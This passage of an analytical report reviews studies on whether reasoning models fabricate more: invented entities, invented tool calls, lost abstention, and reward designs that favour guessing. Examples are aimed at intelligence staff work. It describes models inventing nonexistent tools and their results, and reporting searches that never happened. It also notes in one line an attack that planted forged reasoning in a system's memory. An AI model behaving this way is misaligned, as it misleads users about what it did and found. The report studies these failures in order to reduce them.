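Every question in TriviaQA has an answer, but an analyst may unknowingly ask about something that does not exist, such as an exercise that a source misreported. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on such questions, using 62,411 invented terms and names such as "Hama Battle of Fort" and "Delta Air train crash". Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names and discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. No informative answer about an invented thing can be right, so the wrong-answer rate and the guessing rate both equal the share of questions that a model answers instead of declining.

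The table gives these rates for some of the models on invented names of events, works and places.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2% | 66.8% | 48.5% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
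| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1% | 8.3% | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

The reasoning models, in the top three rows, fabricated far more than most of the others. They did much better when asked whether the thing existed, so an analyst has good reason to ask that first.

Even so, the results do not consistently link reasoning to more fabrication. Gemma 3 12B, the worst model in the table, is not a reasoning model, and GPT-OSS fabricated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on all four kinds of question. The GPT-OSS comparison covers only one model at two settings, though, and Jung and Gonen counted only the runs that reached a final answer. GPT-OSS tended to exceed the length limit at medium effort, so its two rates may be based on different questions.

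Comparing reasoning models with the rest again means comparing whole products, which may differ in more than reasoning. Jung and Gonen did not test Qwen2.5-32B, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and they list Qwen3 8B in only one mode. The models that declined most often on invented names also tended to decline more often on common real ones, so part of their advantage may be general caution.

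These results probably carry over to obscure officers and units. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented, rare and common subjects, across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type. The rate for invented subjects correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real ones, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones.

### Invented tools

A model can also invent the means of finding an answer. Many products let a model call tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine or a database. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one. One request was for the current time in Park Forest Village. A model that fabricates will call a nonexistent clock function and make up the result. In staff work, a model might report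 that a database search found no record of Colonel Dosek when it had no database to search.

Yin and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and the models invented or misused tools more often with thinking on in all four comparisons. With an irrelevant tool, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 36.2% (107 requests) to 56.8% (168 requests). The other three increases were only 4, 11 and 12 requests and could be chance. Thinking made the Qwen3 models more accurate on trivia but, if anything, less reliable with tools, so it may well reduce fabrication in some tasks and increase it in others.

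In their most informative experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, on tool-use tasks in two ways. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward function and other training settings were the same.

| Version | Fabrication with no tool | Fabrication with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
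|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

This is the best evidence so far that reasoning itself can cause fabrication. The third premise nearly holds, because the two trained versions were designed to differ only in the reasoning step. Yin and colleagues also tested some other explanations. Training on mathematics problems alone also raised the rate of invented tools, so practice with tools cannot be the whole cause. The version with reasoning followed instructions almost as well as the original model (59.8 against 62.4 on one test), so a general decline in following instructions is not a good explanation.

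The problem was also hard to remove. An instruction not to use tools the user had not provided lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest answers lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

There are still two reasons for doubt. First, the version with reasoning learned its task, calling tools, much better than the version without. It may have invented more tools because it had learned more thoroughly to call them, whether or not the reasoning itself contributed. Stopping its training early, when its reward matched the other version's 0.28, would help to separate these explanations. Second, Yin and colleagues measured only invented tools, such as a clock function, which are quite different from an invented biography.

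### Long answers

A leadership profile contains many claims, so tests that require long answers resemble it more than trivia questions do. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used six sets of such tests, including one on biographies. A program split each answer into separate claims and checked each claim against web search results. On average, the hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for the reasoning model QwQ-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B.

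This is more worrying than the short-answer results for a staff that wants written profiles. But it is not a controlled test of reasoning, because the paired models also differ in their training and in how much detail they give. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning that concentrates on mathematics and code and neglects facts.

They then trained a model to reason with a reward for factual accuracy:

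Reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μB*

Here *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that the search results support. *B* is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. *λ* and *μ* set the weights of the last two terms. The first term alone would favour short, safe answers. An answer with nine supported claims out of nine scores 9/10 = 0.90, while one with 45 out of 50 scores 45/51 = 0.88, despite having five times as many supported claims. The second term corrects for this by rewarding detail.

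The third term keeps the answer relevant to the question. When Chen and colleagues asked an early version of the model who Leon Wildes is, it called him an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A model could pad a profile of Colonel Dosek in the same way, with true statements about his country's army.

With the full reward, the hallucination rate was an average of 23.1 points lower than the original model's, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. This shows that a model trained to reason need not fabricate more than the model it came from, but it does not isolate the effect of reasoning, since the reward for facts was also new.

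### A stricter test

Yu and colleagues propose a test for the causal claim. One specified change must improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability, with everything else matched. For a comparison *j*, let Δ*R*ⱼ be the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F*ⱼ the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. The test result is:

*D*ⱼ = 1 if Δ*R*ⱼ > *δ*_R and Δ*F*ⱼ < −*δ*_F, and 0 otherwise

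The margins *δ*_R and *δ*_F are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, and researchers must choose them before seeing the results. A comparison of thinking modes must use the same model and change only the mode. A comparison of training methods must start from the same model and change only the factor under test. Both kinds of comparison must use the same questions and graders throughout.

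The results must also rule out chance. Suppose both margins are 2 points, and a change raises a model's mathematics score by 10 points, give or take 3, and lowers its factual accuracy by 5 points, give or take 2. The real loss is then at least 3 points, and the comparison meets the test. If the uncertainty about the loss were 4 points, the real loss might be only 1 point, and the comparison would not meet the test.

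Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources, 34 from their own collection and 24 from further searches. None meets the test, even without its requirements on margins and statistical uncertainty. Yao and colleagues compared twelve pairs in which the data, rewards and training algorithms vary together. Chen and colleagues compared models that differ in more than reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed, but the prompts and randomness settings differed between modes. Factual accuracy also rose on average in their study, whereas the test requires it to fall.

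The training experiment by Yin and colleagues comes closest to meeting the test. The version trained with reasoning earned 0.17 more reward than the version trained without it, and fabricated 48.8 points more often when it had no tool. Both differences are in the direction the test requires. But the test concerns factual reliability, and Yu and colleagues cite this work as evidence about failures of action. Reward on the training task is also a weak measure of general reasoning ability.

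None of this shows that reasoning does no harm. A study can fail the test because the harm is absent or because the researchers did not measure what the test requires. Yu and colleagues attribute their result to how researchers designed and reported the studies, and say it leaves the trade-off unresolved. The same standard would count against the claim that reasoning makes models more factual, since the evidence for the two-stage models' gains in Yao and colleagues' study has the same weaknesses as the evidence for the other models' losses.

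The test also uses averages, which can hide harm to individual answers. Qwen3-32B lost about one in ten of its right answers on TriviaQA when thinking was on, but it would not count as harmed because thinking also corrected other answers. Those corrections would not help a staff that needed one of the lost answers.

A staff choosing between two products does not need to know the cause, because a higher rate of fabrication on relevant questions is a reason for caution either way. The cause matters more to an analyst deciding whether to turn thinking off. The Qwen3 results suggest that turning it off would lose more right answers than it saved on short factual questions, though it might help with requests that depend on a missing tool.

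A better experiment could use an existing design. Researchers could train two versions of one model, as Yin and colleagues did, then give both a separate reasoning test and a set of factual questions, which could include questions about officers and units. They would need to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

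## Why reasoning adds some false statements and removes others

No experiment has cleanly shown that reasoning makes a model less factual, but researchers have proposed several ways it could. Training may reward guesses or make a model less likely to decline a question. A false statement early in a reasoning trace may also lead to others. Reasoning can also help, because writing out related facts sometimes leads the model to recall a fact that a direct answer misses. These effects could all occur in the same model, which may be why the comparisons so far disagree.

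### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than abstaining scores only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Penalty *k* | Answering pays above a confidence of | Expected score of an answer with a 40% chance of being right |
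|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.4 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 |

The same threshold explains why o1 and o3 break even on PersonQA when *k* is about 0.7. At that value, the threshold is about 41%, and about 41% of o3's extra answers were right.

With *k* = 0, only accuracy counts, and OpenAI proves that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while a blank scores zero. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so its expected score is about 0.003 points with *k* = 0 and about −0.99 points with *k* = 1. Reinforcement learning based on accuracy alone will sometimes reward a guess but will never reward an abstention.

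A penalty for wrong answers does not help if abstentions incur it too, as they do in MARGO.

OpenAI's researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. The researchers propose adding an instruction to each question to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not follow from its own formula).

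This argument shows what a model would do if it maximised its score, not what any particular model has learned. It also isn't specific to reasoning models, since developers use these benchmarks for all kinds of models. Reasoning models may be more affected because so much of their training rewards checkable final answers.

The argument also depends on the model being unsure of some facts, as it is after the first stage of training. OpenAI's researchers estimate that a base model's rate of fabrication about facts of a given kind will be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many facts about a colonel like Dosek would appear once or not at all.

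In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, an earlier version of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) also criticize answer-only rewards because they give the algorithm nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a question fails and gets the same score. A model that confidently repeats one wrong answer can therefore stay wrong. The learning signal is also erratic when right answers are rare. By their formula, the ratio of its standard deviation to its average is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. This ratio is 1 when half the attempts succeed and about 10 when one in a hundred does.

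This explains why training might leave wrong answers in place, but not why it would add new ones. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep its outputs varied to find rare right answers, and that this variety produces more false statements. But several studies in the survey by Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes outputs less varied, so their explanation for the new ones is doubtful.

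### Refusals lost in training

A direct test is to count how often a model declines unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) did this with four small models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. From a set of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make some unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. In one problem, someone erases one of several consecutive integers on a blackboard, and the solver must work out which from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the fact that the integers start at 1, so it has no single answer. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

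Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the refusal rate of all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions, even though every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of math word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

Song and colleagues then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture for the three larger models.

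| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Right, MATH-500 | Right, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

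This is good evidence that rewards matter. Both versions of each model had the same starting point and training algorithm, and differed only in a tenth of the problems and what earned a reward on them. The change lowered accuracy by a few points on some mathematics tests.

This evidence is weaker for obscure facts. On a problem that has an answer, a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero. The reward therefore trains a model to recognise questions that have no answer, but not to decline questions whose answers it hasn't learned. Colonel Dosek has a date of birth, so a wrong guess at it would score no worse than a refusal.

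The large gains on factual questions may also be misleading. Every question in that set is unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and the answerable tests used mathematics and science problems. A model that had learned to refuse every question about people and places would therefore have scored very well. The grading also counted only the exact words "I don't know" in the final answer as a refusal, so a model that replied "cannot be determined" would have failed.

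### AbstentionBench and newer models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much wider range of questions, using 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, omit necessary context or concern facts that changed after the model's training, much like the question of who commands a brigade now. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

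Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even in mathematics and science. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention rate did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

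The 24% is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning alone, on text generated by R1. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during fine-tuning and during training on human preferences, then got worse during reinforcement learning that rewarded checkable answers. On questions with missing context, however, it had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. A model can apparently become less likely to abstain in any training stage where nearly every example ends in an answer.

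Two studies from autumn 2026 found that the problem persists, at least in small and medium-sized open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, although their prompt warned them that information might be missing, and the gap was wider than in the ordinary versions. Some of that difference may reflect better answers, because a model that solves more problems has a wider gap even if it abstains just as often. The study also found that at most about a quarter of a trace was needed to identify the missing information. The models then kept reasoning, while human participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable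 ones.

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B correctly abstained on only 47% and 48% of unanswerable questions, while solving over 90% of the answerable ones. The failures may include some unfinished runs, because Li and Gu count those as failures too. But even when Qwen3-4B's trace explicitly noted a missing premise, the model still fabricated an answer more than 40% of the time.

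A two-sentence instruction to abstain from unanswerable questions raised the models' abstention rates to 75% and 79%. Li and Gu then trained each model to behave the same way without the instruction, using only ten updates on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call with the initial rate missing. Both models then abstained on 86% of the unanswerable questions. However, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it wrongly declined 3.2% of them. When they put the missing rate back into the training problem, the benefit disappeared.

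Given how small this change was, the models probably could already detect missing information and learned from the training to act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found internal signs that reasoning models register whether a problem is solvable even when they do not abstain.

Neither of the 2026 studies tested the leading commercial models. Google's Gemini 4 models have low guessing rates, which suggests that not all leading commercial models have this problem.

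### How related facts bring back a memory

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) found that reasoning helps models answer questions like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?", even though there is nothing to work out. The study ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, up to 100 times per question. With thinking on, the models were more likely to reach the right answer at least once, and in some cases the chance nearly doubled. This fits the earlier result that thinking corrected more of Qwen3's trivia answers than it made wrong. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gain probably does not come from breaking the problem into steps.

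Part of the accuracy gain from reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with running the model with thinking turned off, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On SimpleQA, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

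The rest of the gain seems to come from the facts in the trace. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the list to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain and worked better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, Gemini named the wrong king of Nepal with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers supplied the facts about the other kings.

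*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates this kind of recall from inference. Related facts can help a model recall an answer only if it stored that answer during training. A model can infer an answer that it never stored, for instance by working out which Manchester club a band probably played in from what it knows about the city's music scene. But a model may never have stored the year in which an obscure officer such as Dosek attended staff college. In that case, writing out facts about his generation of officers cannot help it recall the year, but might make a wrong year look likely.

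The related facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them using a model with web search, then compared how often reasoning traces with and without a false fact ended in a correct answer.

| Test | All facts in the trace true | At least one fact false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, corrected version | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps do not prove that false facts cause wrong answers, because a hard question could produce both. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten traces that contained a false fact and ten that did not. They plotted the accuracy of the traces with a false fact against the accuracy of the others and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, and they interpreted a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts reduce accuracy.

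That comparison accounts for the difficulty of the question, but not for other differences between traces. If a model confuses a king with a namesake at the start, that confusion will make both the facts and the answer wrong. Longer traces also contain more facts, so they are more likely to include a false one, and a model may write more when its recall is failing. The slopes are weak evidence because each rate may be based on as few as ten traces. The resulting random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line, so a slope somewhat below 1 could appear even if false facts did no harm.

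As Yu and colleagues point out, Gekhman and colleagues observed the false facts rather than inserting them. A better experiment would change one true fact in a trace to a false one, leave the rest of the trace unchanged, and regenerate only the answer.

An analyst can use the correlation between false statements in a trace and wrong answers without knowing its cause. Gekhman and colleagues simulated selecting only traces that contained factual statements, none of them false, and expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A false statement in a visible trace is therefore a reason to distrust the answer.

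### How early errors carry forward

Long traces and long profiles are also more likely to contain errors. Suppose a profile of Colonel Dosek contains ten recalled claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, all ten are true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a check corrects half the errors, each claim has a 97.5% chance of being true, and the probability that all ten are true rises to about 78%.

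Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they always occurred together, 95% of profiles would be entirely true and 5% entirely false. If no profile contained more than one error, only 50% would be entirely true. Each of these cases averages half a false claim per profile, but a commander would much prefer some cases to others.

The share of error-free profiles also doesn't show how many errors follow the first one. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true while everything before it is true, but only a 50% chance once an error has occurred. The share of profiles with no errors is still 60%, because the lower chance applies only after an error, but a flawed profile now contains about 3.5 false claims on average instead of 1.25.

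Checks may not be independent either. If a model confuses Dosek with another officer, it may well repeat the confusion when asked to check its own work. It may therefore catch far fewer than half the errors.

There is some evidence that errors build on one another. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stuck to an early mistake and produced further false statements to justify it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined systems that search and write over many steps. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, over 57% of the errors that seemed to lead to later ones occurred in the first third of the run. That share is partly a product of the method, since an early error is followed by more claims that the researchers could link to it.

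Errors may also become harder to spot as text passes from one model to the next. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a series of models turned raw facts into an edited conclusion, and GPT-4o's detection rate for fabrications fell by 21.1 percentage points over four stages. The share of fabrications that survived was 42.2 points lower with checks between the stages than with the same checks at the end. A staff that uses one model to collect facts and another to draft the estimate would benefit from checking the facts before drafting begins.

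Yu and colleagues found direct evidence of reuse in only one setting, an attack in which a system used forged reasoning that had earlier been planted in its memory. This shows that a model can reuse a false premise, but not that it often does so in ordinary work.

### Rewarding true steps

If false steps lead to false answers, rewarding true steps should help. Li and Ng looked at 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They then designed a reward that covers the steps as well as the answer:

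Reward = *A* + (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)/*n*

*A* is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Each *f* is the score of one of the *n* sentences in the trace: 1 if a supplied text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. A right answer after two supported sentences, one neutral sentence and one contradicted sentence scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. The algorithm also adjusts individual sentences, discouraging a contradicted sentence even in a successful attempt and encouraging a supported one even in a failed attempt.

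Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the models' scores before and after training. For all scores, higher is better.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
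| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains combine the effects of the new reward and extra training. For a fairer comparison, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same questions, rewarding only the answer. The version with step rewards did better on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. But among the three hallucination tests, the largest gains are on HaluEval-QA, where the model only has to choose the correct answer from two, which is easier than writing a profile without inventing anything.

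Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested the idea on small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied text. They were concerned that rewarding only the final answer also reinforces false sentences in traces that happen to end correctly. Their method, FaithRL, cuts a trace at the first unsupported sentence and generates a new continuation from there. It also rewards or penalises each sentence of a trace whose final answer is right. The table gives average results on five tests for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy here is the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

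| Training | Answers supported by the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Reward for the answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Li and Ng's method | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

FaithRL did best on both measures. Li and Ng's method was more accurate than answer-only training, but the text supported fewer of its answers, so this test only partly confirms their results.

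Both studies support the view that errors in the reasoning steps affect the answer, since rewarding better steps produced better answers. But Li and Ng's reward also gives the algorithm something to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong, which could improve results even if false steps did no harm. This explanation is less likely for FaithRL, which scores individual sentences only when the final answer is right.

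In FaithRL, Nie and colleagues replace a faulty reasoning trace with a new continuation from the same opening, and they report that the replacement usually earns a higher reward. This comparison does not isolate the effect of a false fact, because they replace a trace only after finding a fault in it. A new attempt would tend to score better even if the faulty sentence had no effect on the answer.

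Neither study tests the reward-for-guessing argument, because neither rewards a model for declining to answer. Other methods do. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded correct abstention and penalised reasoning that continued after the trace had established whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the traces became 44% shorter. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes TruthRL, whose reward distinguishes right answers, fabrications and expressions of uncertainty. The method significantly reduced hallucination.

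Li and Ng's method and FaithRL also need a text to check each sentence against. Wikipedia can supply one for trivia questions, but there may be no such text on the habits of a foreign colonel.

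## Recall, reading and inference: which parts of a staff product gain from reasoning

Most of the tests so far require a model to recall facts from training. A staff product also contains statements that the model reads in a supplied document or infers from other statements. If reasoning makes some kinds of statement more reliable and others less reliable, its effect on the whole product depends on how many of each kind the product contains.

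### Sorting statements by source

If the model read a statement in a document, an analyst can check it there, but a recalled statement has to be checked against an outside source. If the model inferred the statement, the analyst has to check both the inference and its premises, which the model may have recalled, read or inferred.

Some statements are hard to classify because they combine recall, reading and inference. Suppose a supplied map shows that Colonel Dosek's headquarters is 60 km by road from a river crossing. The model recalls that his type of vehicle averages 40 km/h on such roads, and writes that the brigade can reach the river in an hour and a half. This looks like a plain fact, although the model inferred it from the distance it read and the speed it recalled. If the true speed is 25 km/h, the journey takes 2.4 hours, and checking the division won't reveal the error. Yu and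 colleagues point out that correcting a wrong figure once does not correct later results that reuse it.

An enemy's intention is even harder to assess. Suppose a supplied report states that a bridging company moved up to the river on Monday. The model recalls that this army's doctrine is to bring bridging units forward two days before a crossing, and infers that Dosek intends to cross on Wednesday. It may have misread the report, misremembered the doctrine or overlooked another explanation, such as an exercise. Reasoning could well help the model notice the other explanation, but it cannot recover a doctrine that the model never learned.

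A reader can't always tell where a statement came from. If the file and the profile both date Dosek's command to 2023, the model may have taken the date from the file or recalled it from training. An analyst could test this by changing the date to 2021 in a copy of the file and running the request again. If the new profile still gave 2023, the model probably recalled the date.

Reading can also involve inference. A model that decides whether two reports describe the same battalion is drawing a conclusion, even if every word about the battalion comes from the file. Combining documents therefore counts as inference here.

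### Inference when the premises are supplied

Chess is a fairly clean test of inference, because the model is given the position and the rules are well known. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) asked models roughly 350 questions, such as whether a piece is defended or whether a move would put a king in check. The table shows the share of wrong answers with reasoning off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
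|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.9% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 24.7% |

Many of the questions have only two possible answers, and without reasoning GPT-5.5 did little better than chance on them. With reasoning it made almost no mistakes. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reasoning, because the models had up to 16,000 tokens for thinking but only 256 for an answer. A model without reasoning might have done better if it had room to write out its steps. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini much less when it had to count captures over a long list of moves without seeing the board, where its error rate fell only from 83% to 75%.

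The same study includes a task on which more reasoning did not reduce errors. In a simple simulated world of rooms, gates, fire and floods, the models had to predict the effects of actions and events, such as which floor tiles would still be passable as water spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 19.7% of these questions with thinking off, 24.0% at a medium setting and 27.1% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 25% at every setting.

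Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that open-ended simulation gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states instead of trusting what it has observed. Some of the simulated rooms also contain a notice board with false information, and the models tended to trust written claims over direct observations. An enemy estimate is a forecast that may rest on planted or mistaken reports, so this result may apply to it better than the chess result does.

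### Combining and searching documents

A third part of *HalluWorld* is closer to reading a staff file. The models received long records of software work, up to 60,000 characters each, and answered 529 questions about them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models at different settings.

| Model and setting | All questions | Reading a value | Combining parts of the record | Recognising what the record leaves open |
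|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 86.4 | 81.9 | 91.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 94.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 94.1 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 79.2 | 74.3 | 84.9 | 58.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 82.2 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | 86.2 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 64.4 |

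Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.5 nearly perfect at reading values and combining parts of the record, but it did not reliably help the model recognise when the evidence was insufficient. Each category has only about 105 questions, so the variation in the last column amounts to a handful of answers. Even with reasoning, the model may still fill gaps in the record with invented details.

Reasoning can also help a model find the right document. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 sets of 20 documents and varied the position of the only one that contained the answer. With thinking on, the model's accuracy depended less on where that document was. They then examined 65 questions on which thinking had improved the results. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of these cases and had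 not picked out the most relevant document in 27.7%. They found no clear reason for the remaining third.

These shares cover only the questions where thinking did better, so they don't show how often it did worse. The other 19 documents in each set were also chosen at random. Reconciling two intelligence reports that disagree about the same battalion would be harder than working with such a set.

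### Long professional tasks

The closest public tests to staff work come from business and law. AA-Briefcase contains 91 tasks, such as writing a board presentation from company files, across four simulated projects. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes nearly 2,000 source files, including thousands of fragmented and sometimes contradictory emails and chat messages. Graders check each product against a list of requirements and compare its analysis and presentation with another model's.

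At launch in June 2026, the best model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, but only about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Combining many documents was therefore still hard, even for reasoning models.

More reasoning effort improves results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard, which uses Elo ratings, a scale on which the higher-rated competitor tends to win direct comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1,681 at high effort, 1,758 at extra high and 1,796 at maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1,676, 1,737 and 1,781 at the same settings. These gains far exceed the margins of error, which are about 10 points. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus's 115-point gain from high to maximum effort corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. But the rating combines correctness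 with analytical quality and presentation, and does not count fabrications.

Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* more directly tests the use of long professional documents. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it has 100 PDFs totaling 4,592 pages, and graders apply 1,275 criteria to the answers. GPT-6 Astra led in early September 2026, meeting every criterion on 33.2% of attempts. Another Artificial Analysis article five days later reported 31%, and Surge's own leaderboard lists 34.2%, so differences of two or three points mean little.

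Newer models have barely raised the top score. Gemini 4 Neon now leads Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* leaderboard with 33.4% at high effort and 32.8% at medium, so effort made almost no difference for this model.

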